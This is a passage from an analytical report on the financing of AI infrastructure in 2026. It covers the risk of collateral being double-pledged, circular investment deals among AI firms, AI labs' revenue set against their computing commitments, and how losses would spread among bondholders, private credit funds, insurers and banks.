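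Dimon expected more cases like the two collapses, comparing them to cockroaches. But Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, told investors that some defaults always occur and that these were not evidence of a systemic problem, according to National Law Review. He blamed careless lending in good times.

AI chips resemble Tricolor's car loans in that there are many of them and public notices rarely identify each one. If a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, a $2.6 billion purchase would cover 52,000 chips. Chips are also easy to move, and one neocloud may have several loans against different groups of them.

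But a neocloud usually has a few large customers, whereas Tricolor had tens of thousands of small ones. A lender can ask an AI lab directly whether its contract is real and where it sends its payments. Chips also stay in use for years, while a car-parts company issues new invoices every day and collects the old ones within months. Secret double pledging should be harder in AI than in either of these businesses, provided lenders make the checks.

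### How the safeguards fail

A lien search is the basic safeguard, and a lender needs to repeat it after filing its own notice, in case someone else filed in the meantime. The search fails if the lender uses the wrong name or overlooks a previous owner. It can also find an older lien that the borrower promises to have released later. Nelson Mullins advises lenders to insist on the release of every older lien before they pay out any money, because a missing release can lead to a dispute over who owns the collateral.

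Separate SPVs are meant to keep the chips backing one lender's loan apart from those backing another's. That works only if the parent company transfers the chips to the SPVs and keeps each SPV's money separate. The examiner at First Brands found that the company had extensively mixed the assets, debts and cash of its many subsidiaries, according to 9fin. He thought there was a credible case for asking the court to treat them as one company, with a single pool of assets and debts. Valid liens normally survive this, but each lender then has to prove which assets its lien covers.

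Some lenders to First Brands' SPVs had already tried to get those vehicles out of the bankruptcy. Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Lenders Allege ‘Widespread Fraud’ in Court Filing* (2025) reports that they also alleged the company had given false information in its borrowing-base certificates. A borrowing-base certificate lists a company's available collateral and so determines how much it may borrow. The borrower prepares it, so a lender that doesn't check it is relying on the borrower's word.

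Controlled accounts let a lender see and take the customers' payments before the borrower can spend them. If two lenders expect the same payment, one should soon notice that it has not arrived. Some factoring programmes at First Brands lacked this protection. The company collected the money itself and passed it on, according to Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud*. It could therefore repay the asset manager Leucadia with cash from new factoring deals instead of from customers. Two investors who had put $25 million into Leucadia's programmes sued Leucadia, saying its documents had shown that it controlled the payments.

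Audits can fail because the borrower chooses the auditor. The examiner wrote in an interim report that First Brands picked its outside auditor so that it could "do what we want", according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Report Details First Brands Accounting, Audits* (2026). The examiner also said the auditor's work needed further investigation.

Even an honest inspection can miss a double pledge if it covers only one loan. Suppose two lenders each have a list of the same 10,000 chips. Each lender's inspector visits the data centre, finds every serial number on the list and reports that all the collateral is there. Someone has to compare the two lists to find the overlap. Nelson Mullins recommends that lenders require reports on all of a company's borrowing, identify each asset the same way across every loan, and get direct access to the company's accounting and bank records.

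## Will the revenue that must repay the debt arrive?

AI borrowers' ability to keep paying their debts depends on how much people and businesses spend on AI, and on how much of that money reaches the companies that owe the debt. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations. AI revenue grew very fast in 2026, but by the end of the year it was still small compared with what companies had spent, and promised to spend, on computing.

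### How a customer's payment reaches a lender

The accounts that Anthropic published before listing its shares in November 2026 show much of the chain of payments. A business pays Anthropic to use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic pays a cloud company for computing power. The cloud company pays for electricity, staff and chips, and often rents the building from a developer, which uses the rent to pay its lenders.

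Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent about 58% of it, $9.86 billion, on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Some of the spending on computing was to develop new models.

Investors cover part of OpenAI's costs. The company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the same quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Its revenue was probably no more than about $12.5 billion, so it spent at least $2 for every dollar it earned. A landlord receives the same rent whether the money came from customers or investors, but investors can lose confidence and stop paying while customers are still using the product.

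Anthropic is bound more firmly to its computing suppliers than its customers are to Anthropic. Most of its customers pay for what they use and can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic must pay for much of its computing even if it doesn't use it. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in November, almost all for computing, according to the filing cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue.

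That comparison makes Anthropic look weaker than it is, because many healthy businesses sell without long contracts. Existing customers were also spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic has begun offering lower prices to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years, and its contracted revenue rose by $3 billion in the third quarter. But if demand falls, Anthropic's revenue can drop within weeks, and it will still have years of bills to pay.

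### Contracts that rest on a few customers

Anthropic has about 40 million small customers and more than 11,900 that each spent at least $100,000 in the past year. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and 21% in the third quarter. None provided more than 10% over the nine months.

Cloud companies and landlords depend on far fewer customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic had promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX. The promise is part of those suppliers' backlog, meaning signed orders they have not yet delivered. A large backlog reassures lenders, but this part of it depends on one company that was still making an operating loss in the third quarter.

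OpenAI is a major customer of Nvidia and Oracle. In December, news that it had missed its revenue targets set off a fall in Asian technology shares, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026). Neoclouds can depend on even fewer customers. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan, for example, is backed by one customer's contract. Anthropic also buys from two smaller neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda. A fund that lends to a neocloud, a developer and a vehicle that owns chips may therefore be relying on the same AI lab for all three loans.

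### A circular deal, step by step

Google's relationship with Anthropic is an example of circular financing. Google owns shares in Anthropic, sells it computing power, and competes with it through its own Gemini models. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. It also announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for five gigawatts of capacity based on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, in a statement published by GIC, a Singaporean state investor in Anthropic.

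In 2026, outside lenders became part of this relationship. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis from a marketplace for private companies' shares, describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging. As reported, it would work like this:

1. Google invests in Anthropic, which can spend the money on computing or anything else.
2. An SPV borrows about $31 billion through two sets of senior notes, and $4.5 billion through junior notes that rank behind them.
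3. The SPV buys TPUs. The suppliers receive the price up front, although Anthropic will take years to pay for using the chips.
4. Anthropic leases the chips for data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. It pays the rent with money from its customers and investors.
5. The SPV uses the rent to pay the noteholders.
6. If the chips lose too much value, Broadcom covers some of the shortfall on the senior notes.

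By June nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed. Sacra reports that Anthropic's later filing disclosed an agreement to lease Google chips through Broadcom, so some version of the deal probably went ahead.

If the notes paid 7% interest and the SPV repaid them in five equal yearly payments, it would need about $8.7 billion a year. That is about an eighth of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic could afford the rent if revenue stayed near that level.

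In a simpler circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer and gets the money back as sales. Here the noteholders pay for the chips and rely on rent from Anthropic, which may pay it partly with Google's investment. The noteholders carry much of the risk that the customer will fail, while the suppliers have already made their sale.

If businesses suddenly used Claude much less, Anthropic's revenue would fall. Its shares would also lose value, so it would have trouble raising money to replace the lost revenue. The TPUs would be worth less because their main user would need fewer of them. The noteholders' borrower, its funding and their collateral would therefore all weaken at the same time. Broadcom might have to cover the shortfall while selling fewer chips itself.

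### How common is circular financing?

BIS staff published *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) in October 2026 as BIS Bulletin 137. They started with 1,246 AI firms, from chip makers to sellers of finished applications. They used one commercial database to find investments between these firms and another to find which of them traded with each other, then checked the results by hand. They found 972 investment relationships between AI firms from 2021 to 2025.

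They called a relationship circular if the two firms also traded at any time in those five years. There are three ways this can happen:

- The investor sells goods or services to the firm it funds. This was the most common pattern, at 64%.
- The investor buys from the firm it funds, as when a cloud company finances a supplier of computing power.
- Each firm sells to the other. Google and Anthropic arguably fit here, because Google sells computing to Anthropic and also offers Claude through its own cloud.

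About 16.1% of investment deals between AI firms were circular, but they made up 46.4% of the total value. The average circular deal was therefore about 4.5 times as large as the average non-circular deal.

The 46.4% is a share of investment, so it does not mean that AI firms get nearly half their revenue from their own investors. It includes the whole of a funding round if even one AI investor in the round trades with the firm. If a chip maker that trades with the firm puts $100 million into a $10 billion round, all $10 billion counts as circular. Frost and colleagues could not see how much each investor had contributed, so the true share of money from trading partners is probably well below 46.4%.

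Their definition is also much broader than the one behind Graph 13.C in the June BIS report. That graph covers deals in which hyperscalers take stakes in AI labs in exchange for the labs' promises to buy from them. Frost and colleagues required no such exchange. A firm that invested in a start-up in 2021 and bought unrelated software from it in 2025 would count. The researchers also measured money firms had already invested by 2025, whereas the June graph shows future purchases, so neither number can be used to check the other.

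The International Monetary Fund (IMF) took a narrower approach, examining 14 publicly disclosed deals since 2023. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026), an October summary of the IMF's work, reports that investors led by hyperscalers had put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt, and had secured $1.4 trillion of promised purchases. The AI companies owed about $320 billion of the debt.

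Even if those companies spent all of the equity and all of their own debt on the purchases, they would cover only $620 billion, or 44% of what they had promised. The other $780 billion would have to come from their customers, later investors or other borrowing, so the deals are only partly circular.

In April, the IMF said the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October, it listed a fall in the prices of AI shares and debt among the three main risks to financial conditions, and said that circular deals could make such a fall worse.

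### Why would a company finance its own customer?

Frost and colleagues give some good reasons for companies to finance their customers or suppliers. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and how quickly that use is growing, so it may recognise a promising borrower before a bank does, since the bank may have to wait for the customer's accounts. A company that needs scarce chips or electricity may have to help pay for the factory or power supply before it can get them.

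But a supplier also has a reason to be less careful than a bank. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a neocloud, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back as revenue, and if the chips cost $4 billion to make, it has in effect paid $4 billion for its shares. It might therefore accept a share price that an outside investor would refuse. A lender could be misled if it treats the investment as strong evidence that the neocloud is worth that price.

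The IMF's main concern was what it called "wrong-way risk", where a supplier invests in a customer and its shares and loans lose value at the same time as its sales to that customer fall. An ordinary loss of business can then become more serious for the customer's outside lenders, because its largest supplier is also one of its main sources of new money and may now be short of cash itself. Telecoms equipment makers lent to their own customers in a similar way before the crash of 2001.

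Neither reading excludes the other. A supplier can know its customer well and still lose money with it, if demand for AI falls everywhere.

### How does AI revenue compare with the bills?

OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, after rising 50% between the second and third quarters. It ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped for, according to Landymore's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Annualised revenue scales up the recent pace to a full year. OpenAI's figure also includes projected customer usage, so it is less reliable than audited revenue.

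In *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) linked the slowdown to GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. But the model came out in mid-November, so it can hardly explain two months without growth. OpenAI says that its advertising business is growing rapidly and that it sees new opportunities in cybersecurity.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year before, though its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. The table compares both labs' revenue with some of the sector's costs, using the lower figure for Anthropic calculated from its published accounts.

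| Yearly amount | |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, at its November pace | $50 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace | $68 billion |
| Anthropic's commitments due in the 12 months after September | $70 billion |
| Interest at 6% on $1.3 trillion of AI debt | $78 billion |
| Payments needed to recover hyperscalers' capex of 2025 and 2026 | $214 billion |

The $1.3 trillion covers public debt and private data-centre deals. The last row is a rough calculation based on capex of about $380 billion in 2025 and $690 billion in 2026. It assumes that a quarter went on buildings that last 20 years and the rest on equipment that lasts five. At 6% interest, the companies would have to earn about $214 billion a year for five years, after paying for power and staff, to get their money back.

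The two labs' combined revenue of $118 billion is just over half of that. The labs also have to pay staff and other suppliers, so only part of their revenue can go to the hyperscalers. However, the comparison leaves out what hyperscalers earn by selling AI services to many other customers and by using AI to improve their own products, such as advertising. Some of their capex is unrelated to AI, and many of the sites they paid for in 2026 have not opened yet. The table shows how far revenue still has to grow, but it does not establish that the revenue will never arrive.

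Whether the debt can be repaid also depends on who owes it. At the pace of the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations bring in about as much in six months as the interest in the table. Hyperscalers could therefore pay their share for years without any profit from AI, but most neoclouds and developers could not.

### Why better AI may not bring more profit

An AI model can become more useful without earning its owner more money, because competition may push prices down as fast as quality improves. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion because customers used Claude much more.

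Pressure on prices will probably increase. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, and Google can serve its models on its own chips. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI publish models that customers can run through other providers. Customers can also switch suppliers easily. Spellbook, which reviews contracts for lawyers, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra.

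A price cut can hurt an AI lab while raising the income of the company that rents it computing capacity. Suppose a lab sells 100 tasks at $1 each and spends $58 on computing. Competition then cuts the price to 60 cents, and customers buy 150 tasks, which brings in $90. If each task costs as much to compute as before, the lab's computing bill rises to $87, leaving $3 for staff and research, down from $42.

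Now suppose that better software also cuts the computing per task by 40%. The lab's bill falls to about $52, and it makes a reasonable profit. But it rents 10% less computing than at the start, even though customers get 50% more work done. A data-centre lender could therefore lose income even as AI improved, more people used it and the labs made money.

Anthropic's computing costs have risen faster than its sales. Its revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that this took the company back to an operating loss. Anthropic mainly blames $5 billion of computing that it rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its longer contracts.

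### The case that demand will cover the debt

That $5 billion is also evidence that computing capacity was scarce. Anthropic paid extra because it needed more than its long contracts provided. A lender whose borrower had an empty data centre that autumn would probably have found a tenant for it.

The $567 million operating loss was also less serious than it looked, because it included $2 billion of charges for matching donations that required no cash in the quarter. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the company profitable on this basis and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

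Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its stock-market listing, the largest on record, then raised $81 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that existing owners planned to sell only about 3% of the shares, with the company selling the rest. If the sale followed that plan, Anthropic would have roughly $210 billion, three times the commitments due in the first year.

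After that year, Anthropic's commitments average about $116 billion a year through 2030. If it kept spending $58 of every $100 in revenue on computing, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly three times its third-quarter pace. Growing 10% a quarter, it would reach that level by the middle of 2029, about halfway through the period. Its slowest quarterly growth in 2026 so far was 47%, so it could slow considerably and still pay. But it will probably sign more contracts, which would require faster growth.

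Businesses may well have room to spend more on AI. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 decision-makers from the first half of 2026, in which 63% gave AI no more than a tenth of their technology budget and 78% planned to spend more in the next year. However, companies may not follow through on these plans, and the small budget shares could also mean that most companies have not found enough uses for AI.

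Demand may still be growing despite OpenAI's trouble. If Sacra's estimate is right, Anthropic added more than $10 billion to its annualised revenue after the summer, and some of that may have come from OpenAI's customers. Which lab wins matters little to a lender whose loans are spread across many data centres, but it matters a great deal to one that financed a single lab's data centre, because the winner may do its computing elsewhere.

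### The case that it will not

The pessimists' best evidence is that OpenAI, one of the two largest AI labs, stopped growing while it was still losing more than $4 billion a month. The *Financial Times* reported that it was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target, according to Landymore. At OpenAI's third-quarter rate of loss, $20 billion would last less than five months. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, Anthropic's reserves would not help OpenAI's landlords.

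Anthropic's ability to meet its commitments depends on continued revenue growth, and it expects its growth rate to decline over time. If its revenue stayed at $68 billion, spending all of it on computing would still leave the company about $48 billion a year short of its commitments after the first year. Even with no other costs, its reserves would cover that gap for only about four years. About half of the $895.4 billion is due between 2031 and 2045, so lenders who depend on those payments are relying on a market that nobody can forecast.

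Competition may also have led the sector to build too much. The BIS illustrated this in June with a model of a contest. In the textbook version, each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If four equal companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, each does best by spending just under $19 billion. Together they spend $75 billion, for a combined profit of $25 billion. If the market turns out to be worth only $50 billion, the sector loses $25 billion.

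The BIS's model also includes debt and companies' investments in each other. In its bad scenario, AI raises productivity by half as much as expected and some of the financing disappears. The more the companies have already committed, the worse the result. The model is a good explanation of how overbuilding could happen, but the size of the loss comes from the assumed 50% shortfall in productivity gains.

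The BIS also modelled a longer-term danger, in which AI replaces so many workers that consumers can no longer afford what companies produce. Economic growth rises at first and later falls below its old trend. In another of the four scenarios, AI makes growth accelerate. Lenders with bonds maturing in the 2040s can lose most of what they lent if demand disappoints, but they get only their interest and their money back if AI transforms the economy.

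The optimistic case is stronger for payments due in the next year or two, at least from Anthropic and the hyperscalers, because those companies already have the cash. It is much weaker for neoclouds and developers that depend on OpenAI, because OpenAI's investors would have to keep covering its losses until growth returned. One year of very fast growth is weak evidence that debt relying on new contracts in the 2030s will be repaid.

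## Which lenders and investors hold the risk?

Bond funds, insurers, pension funds, private credit funds and banks all hold AI debt, but no public register shows how much each one has. Many hold it indirectly. For example, a retired person's annuity may come from an insurer that has invested in a fund. That fund may have lent to an SPV that rents its data centre to a hyperscaler. If the rent stops, each holder's options depend on its place in that chain. The selling times below are rough and assume calm markets.

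| Holder | Claim | What it can seize | How soon it could sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of hyperscaler bonds | General claim on the whole company | No particular asset | Days |
| Buyer of an SPV's private bonds | Rent, plus any guarantee from the tenant | The site, or the owner's stake in it | Days or weeks, to other large institutions |
| Holder of rent-backed securities | Share of the rent from one or more sites | The sites, through a trustee | Days for the safest class, longer for the rest |
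| Private credit fund | Loan to a company or an SPV | Chips, contracts or a site, if the loan has collateral | Weeks or months, often with the borrower's consent |
| Bank that lends to a fund | Loan to the fund | The fund's loans, or its right to call in money from its investors | Rarely sells, and waits for repayment |
| Investor in a private credit fund | Share of the fund | Nothing | A little each quarter, or not for years |

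Insurers and pension funds can appear in several of these rows at once.

### Bonds that trade

Buyers of hyperscaler bonds are the least likely to lose money through a default, because the whole company owes them the money. PIMCO analysts wrote in May that four of the five hyperscalers had barely any debt once their cash was subtracted. But they reported forecasts that capex would absorb 94% of the five companies' operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023. PIMCO knows this market well but has a stake in it, since it was the main buyer of the bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus.

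These bondholders can sell within days, though perhaps at a loss. A 30-year bond that pays 5% falls in price by about 14% if investors start to demand 6%, even if nobody expects the company to default. Many of the people exposed to this risk did not choose to lend to AI companies. A fund that tracks a bond index usually has to buy more of a company's bonds as it borrows more, so savers in such funds have been lending more to hyperscalers.

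Rent-backed securities can also trade, but their holders depend on rent from particular buildings. The securities usually come in ranked classes. Suppose an SPV owes $40 million a year to the senior class and $10 million to the junior class. If rent falls from $60 million to $45 million, the senior holders are still paid in full and the junior holders get half of what they are owed. No single holder can take over a site. A trustee or loan servicer acts for all of them, often after a vote, which takes time.

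### How much have private credit funds lent to AI?

The *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (May 2026) put AI's share of private credit deals at 34% in 2025, up from an average of 17% over the previous five years. The report comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The BIS gave a much lower figure in June. It said direct lending funds, the dominant lenders in private credit, had quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. The January estimate put AI companies alone at nearly 8% of private credit lending.

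These figures are compatible because the 34% covers one year's new deals, while the two lower figures cover all the loans that funds still hold, including those from before the boom. The 15% also includes information technology companies outside AI.

New deals change a portfolio slowly. Suppose AI makes up 8% of a fund's loans, borrowers repay a fifth of the portfolio each year, and the fund lends 34% of the repaid money to AI. AI's share would rise to about 13% after one year and 17% after two. If lending continued at the pace of 2025, the average fund would become much more exposed to AI.

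None of these percentages measures only data-centre lending. The FSB defines private credit as loans that non-banks negotiate directly with medium-sized companies, and estimates that these totalled $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. Private lenders bought Hyperion's $27.3 billion of bonds, but the bonds fit that definition poorly, so the FSB's total probably misses much of the money in the largest projects.

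The FSB cites a Morgan Stanley projection from August 2025 that AI infrastructure would cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028. Outside investors would supply $1.5 trillion, including $800 billion from private credit. The total already looks low, because current actual and forecast figures put capex at five hyperscalers alone at about $1.9 trillion for 2025 to 2027. Private credit's projected share is harder to check.

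Private credit funds would struggle to sell a data-centre loan quickly at full price, but they may not need to. Most are closed-end, which means investors commit their money for years and cannot demand it back. Such a fund can wait for a new tenant or renegotiate the loan, whereas a lender that needed cash might have to sell the site to the first bidder. Private credit lending also held steady during the pandemic, when issuance of high-yield bonds and leveraged loans fell sharply, though governments were then supporting many of the borrowers.

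Five asset managers account for about a third of all loan commitments in private credit and private equity worldwide. Each runs many separate funds, and the creditors of a fund that loses money normally have no claim on the others. But if a manager misjudges data centres, several of its funds may make the same mistake.

### Insurers and pension funds

Private credit is loosely regulated, as Wu notes, but much of its money comes from insurers and pension funds, which have stricter rules. A life insurer that will pay annuities for decades can hold a loan it cannot sell, and it earns extra interest for doing so. Pension funds are in a similar position, and some in Canada also lend directly, mostly in the United States and Europe.

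Insurers' holdings look modest in total. The FSB reports that private credit may make up about 10% of North American life insurers' portfolios and 3% of other insurers'. The proxy behind these figures counts privately placed debt and debt with private ratings, so it would probably include an insurer's share of a deal like Hyperion. In most countries, supervisors put private credit at less than 5% of the insurance sector's assets.

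Insurers with private equity links take more of this risk than the average insurer. Private equity firms now control American insurers with nearly $900 billion of liabilities to policyholders and others, up from $67 billion in 2012. At the end of 2024, structured securities made up about 27% of the portfolios of insurers with private equity links, compared with 12% at other large insurers. These securities include claims on pools of company loans as well as on rent, so the gap shows that these insurers hold more complicated debt but does not establish that they hold more data centre debt.

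Sometimes the firm that owns the insurer also manages the securities the insurer buys. The firm may then earn fees for making the loan, managing it and running the insurer. This can work well because the firm knows the loan better than an outside buyer would, but nobody involved has an obvious reason to argue for a lower valuation. The FSB adds that small, little-known rating agencies sometimes provide the private ratings that insurers use for regulatory purposes. A generous rating could let an insurer set aside too little capital for the loan's risk.

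There is less evidence on pension funds, and the FSB gives no figure for the data-centre debt they own. In the euro area, insurers and pension funds together make up 43% of the investors in private debt funds, and households make up 2%.

### How banks come back in

Banks lend to private credit funds, so they can lose money on data centres they never lent to directly. FSB figures from five jurisdictions show about $220 billion of credit lines to these funds, including undrawn amounts. Estimates from commercial data range from $270 billion to $500 billion. In the official figures, the credit lines are less than 0.5% of the banks' total assets.

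If AI companies account for 8% of the lending behind those lines, banks' indirect exposure to them is roughly $18 billion to $40 billion. This estimate is crude because funds that borrow from banks may lend more or less to AI than other funds do. The amount is also small, given that CoreWeave alone arranged $14.2 billion of chip-backed loans between March and August 2026.

A bank's risk depends heavily on what it can seize:

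- A **subscription line** is the most common type of loan to a fund and usually lasts one to three years. The bank's collateral is the fund's right to demand money that its investors have promised but not yet paid in. The bank is relying on insurers and pension funds to keep that promise, and has little direct interest in a data centre's value.
- In **fund portfolio financing**, the bank lends against a pool of the fund's own loans. The fund usually bears the first 30% to 40% of losses on the pool. If the bank's loan grows too large for the eligible collateral, the fund has to repay some of it or add more loans.

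The second arrangement protects the bank better, but the fund may need cash at once if a data-centre loan no longer qualifies as collateral, even if the borrower has not missed a payment.

A few banks do most of this lending. Five provide 63% of the bank credit promised to American business development companies (BDCs), and ten provide 84%. At the end of 2023, loans to private credit funds made up 0.2% of total assets at the median bank in a Hong Kong Monetary Authority study of banks worldwide, but 4.4% at the most exposed one.

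These figures leave out other bank exposures, including the funding lines to data-centre SPVs that the BIS described in March. About half of private credit funds' borrowers also have a bank credit line, according to a study the FSB cites. A company in trouble can draw on that line just as the fund's managers grow more worried about their own loan.

Some risk that banks have sold can return to them. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps a group of loans but pays investors to cover part of any losses. Private credit funds are the main investors in these deals in Europe. If the bank has also lent to one of those funds, a large loss could leave the fund unable to repay the bank.

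First Brands, the car-parts maker that failed in 2025, showed how these links can overlap. Banks had lent to the company and to private credit funds and other investors exposed to it. Some insurers had insured its debts. The FSB found that the companies that failed around that time had creditors across 11 jurisdictions, and says that several of the connections became fully clear only when the companies defaulted. Markets absorbed the losses without much strain. A large data-centre project could have lenders with equally complex connections, but the First Brands case cannot show how serious the project's failure would be.

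### Investors who want their money back

Individual investors' share of private credit assets in the United States rose from almost nothing to about 13% in a decade. Many invest through semi-liquid funds, which hold loans that last for years but let investors withdraw money at set times. A typical fund limits withdrawals to 5% of its value each quarter.

In early 2026, investors in several funds asked to withdraw more than the funds' limits allowed. At a $33 billion fund run by Cliffwater, requests reached 14%, according to a Bloomberg report that the FSB cites. If a fund pays out 5% when investors ask for 14%, each investor receives about 36 cents of every dollar requested. If every investor asked to withdraw everything, more than 80% of their money would still be in the fund a year later.

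Such a limit protects the fund from having to sell loans in a hurry. It can also make investors more anxious, and those who expect to receive only part of what they request have a reason to request more. The FSB thinks limits may have encouraged further requests.

The BIS reported that some other funds had sold assets to return money to investors though no contract required it, presumably to protect their reputations. Such a fund will find it easiest to sell its best loans, which leaves the remaining investors with the weaker ones. It can also draw on its credit line from a bank, which means the bank lends it more as it weakens.

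Neither the BIS nor the FSB attributes these withdrawals to data-centre loans. But if withdrawals continued, the same funds would be poorly suited to holding such loans, because a half-built site is among the hardest assets to sell within a quarter.

### Loans that lose if AI succeeds

Private credit has also lent heavily to software companies, which could lose customers as AI improves. BIS staff wrote about this risk in the March 2026 *Quarterly Review*, and by July they had estimated in the BIS study that BDCs had about $115 billion of loans to software firms, roughly a fifth of all their lending. A lender with both software and data-centre loans is therefore exposed both to AI doing very well, which would hurt its software loans, and to AI disappointing, which would hurt its data-centre loans.

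Most BDCs probably do not have this combination themselves. According to the study, software makes up more than 80% of their technology lending, which leaves less than $29 billion for all other technology companies. Some data-centre loans may be classified under property or another sector. Still, an asset manager that runs several types of fund, or an insurer or pension fund that invests in them, is more likely to have both exposures.

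Opposite risks only partly cancel out for a lender. Suppose a pension fund has $50 million in software loans and $50 million in data-centre loans, all paying 9% a year. If AI succeeds and the software loans lose a fifth of their value, the fund loses $10 million. Its data-centre loans still pay the same $4.5 million a year. A shareholder in the data centres might have made enough to cover the loss, but a lender gets no share of the extra profit. Having both kinds of loan is still safer than having all $100 million in one of them.

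Both groups of borrowers could also get into trouble at the same time. AI might become good enough to replace a lot of business software and so cheap that the companies renting data centres earn little from it. This is a realistic possibility because competition among AI labs already pushes prices down. Higher interest rates would also hurt both groups, whatever happened to AI.

The July study found that uncertainty about software companies' revenue had not yet affected the loans, and that neither the BDCs nor their shareholders had priced software exposure differently from other lending. That is a little surprising, because fear of AI disruption had hurt private credit funds' shares earlier in the year. Investors may have sold the funds regardless of how many software loans they held.

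BIS staff thought that secured lending and low leverage might limit the spread of losses. The leverage argument is convincing for software loans alone. Suppose a BDC has $100 of loans, a fifth of them to software companies, and has borrowed $50. If it lost every software loan, its shareholders would bear the whole $20 loss, and the banks that lent to it would still be covered.

Collateral offers weaker protection. Doerr (2026) found in *Financing the digital economy* that private credit lenders had helped to finance digital companies by lending against their cash flows and intangible assets. If an AI model can do what a program does, the program loses customers and its code loses value at the same time. The lender can seize the code but may not find a buyer. Chips and buildings are easier to sell than obsolete software, though their prices would also fall in an AI slump.

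The study also cautions that a few large BDCs have lent to the same group of companies, so one company's failure could affect several BDCs. The extra interest that borrowers pay over safe rates had also recently shrunk, which leaves lenders with less income to set against losses.

### Where the data stop

Adding up every holder's exposure would count much of the debt twice. Suppose a fund lends $100 million to a data centre, using $40 million from a bank, $45 million from insurers and pension funds, and $15 million from individuals. The fund reports a loan of $100 million and its backers report another $100 million between them, although the data centre has received only $100 million.

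The official figures are also old for such a fast-growing market. Much of the FSB's evidence on banks dates from the end of 2024 or earlier, before most AI debt existed. Some authorities could not provide all the details. For example, the United States, which has the largest market, faced restrictions on sharing its breakdown of bank loans to funds by type.

A more basic problem is that reports usually identify only the first owner of the debt. PIMCO bought most of Hyperion's bonds, but it invests clients' money, and the public does not know how much of the risk each client bears. Eren described the off-balance-sheet arrangements behind AI investment as complex. Each SPV or fund involved can put another company between the building and the people who would lose money on it.

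Outsiders also cannot rely on the reported values. Funds value their loans less often than markets price bonds, and they have considerable discretion in doing so. The FSB heard of managers assigning different values to comparable loans. About 12% of private credit loans let the borrower add interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. This can make sense for a growing company, but it can also be an early sign that the borrower is running out of money.

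European Union regulators can see somewhat more than the public, but not enough to trace a loan through the system. A private credit fund there has to list only the five main instruments it trades. Many loans have no standard identifier for the loan or the borrower, and the fund does not have to report the holdings of the SPVs and other funds it invests in. An EU regulator who suspected that several funds had lent against the same chips could not confirm it from these reports.

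## What would lenders lose if AI revenues disappoint?

If AI revenue fell, some lenders would lose money within months, while others might not lose any for years because most of the sector's payments are fixed by contract. Lenders whose borrowers have short contracts and no wealthy guarantor would probably lose money first. The size of each loss would depend on the sale price of the chips or buildings and on whether a hyperscaler had promised to cover a shortfall.

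### How a shortfall would spread

If an AI lab fell far short of its revenue targets and could not raise enough money from investors, it would first stop buying whatever it had not committed to, such as computing rented at short notice. It would keep paying for the rest under take-or-pay contracts while it had cash. Many announced deals are less binding, and a lab can usually drop a letter of intent at little cost. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, separates signed contracts from announcements and letters of intent, and notes that press totals of $800 billion or more for circular deals mix them.

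The cloud companies that supplied the lab would have spare capacity. They would still owe rent on their existing sites, so they would save money by ordering fewer chips and starting fewer buildings. Contractors and equipment suppliers would lose revenue before most landlords did. Cancellation fees might cover work they had already done, but not the work they had expected next year. Many would then struggle to pay their own lenders, as the BIS warned.

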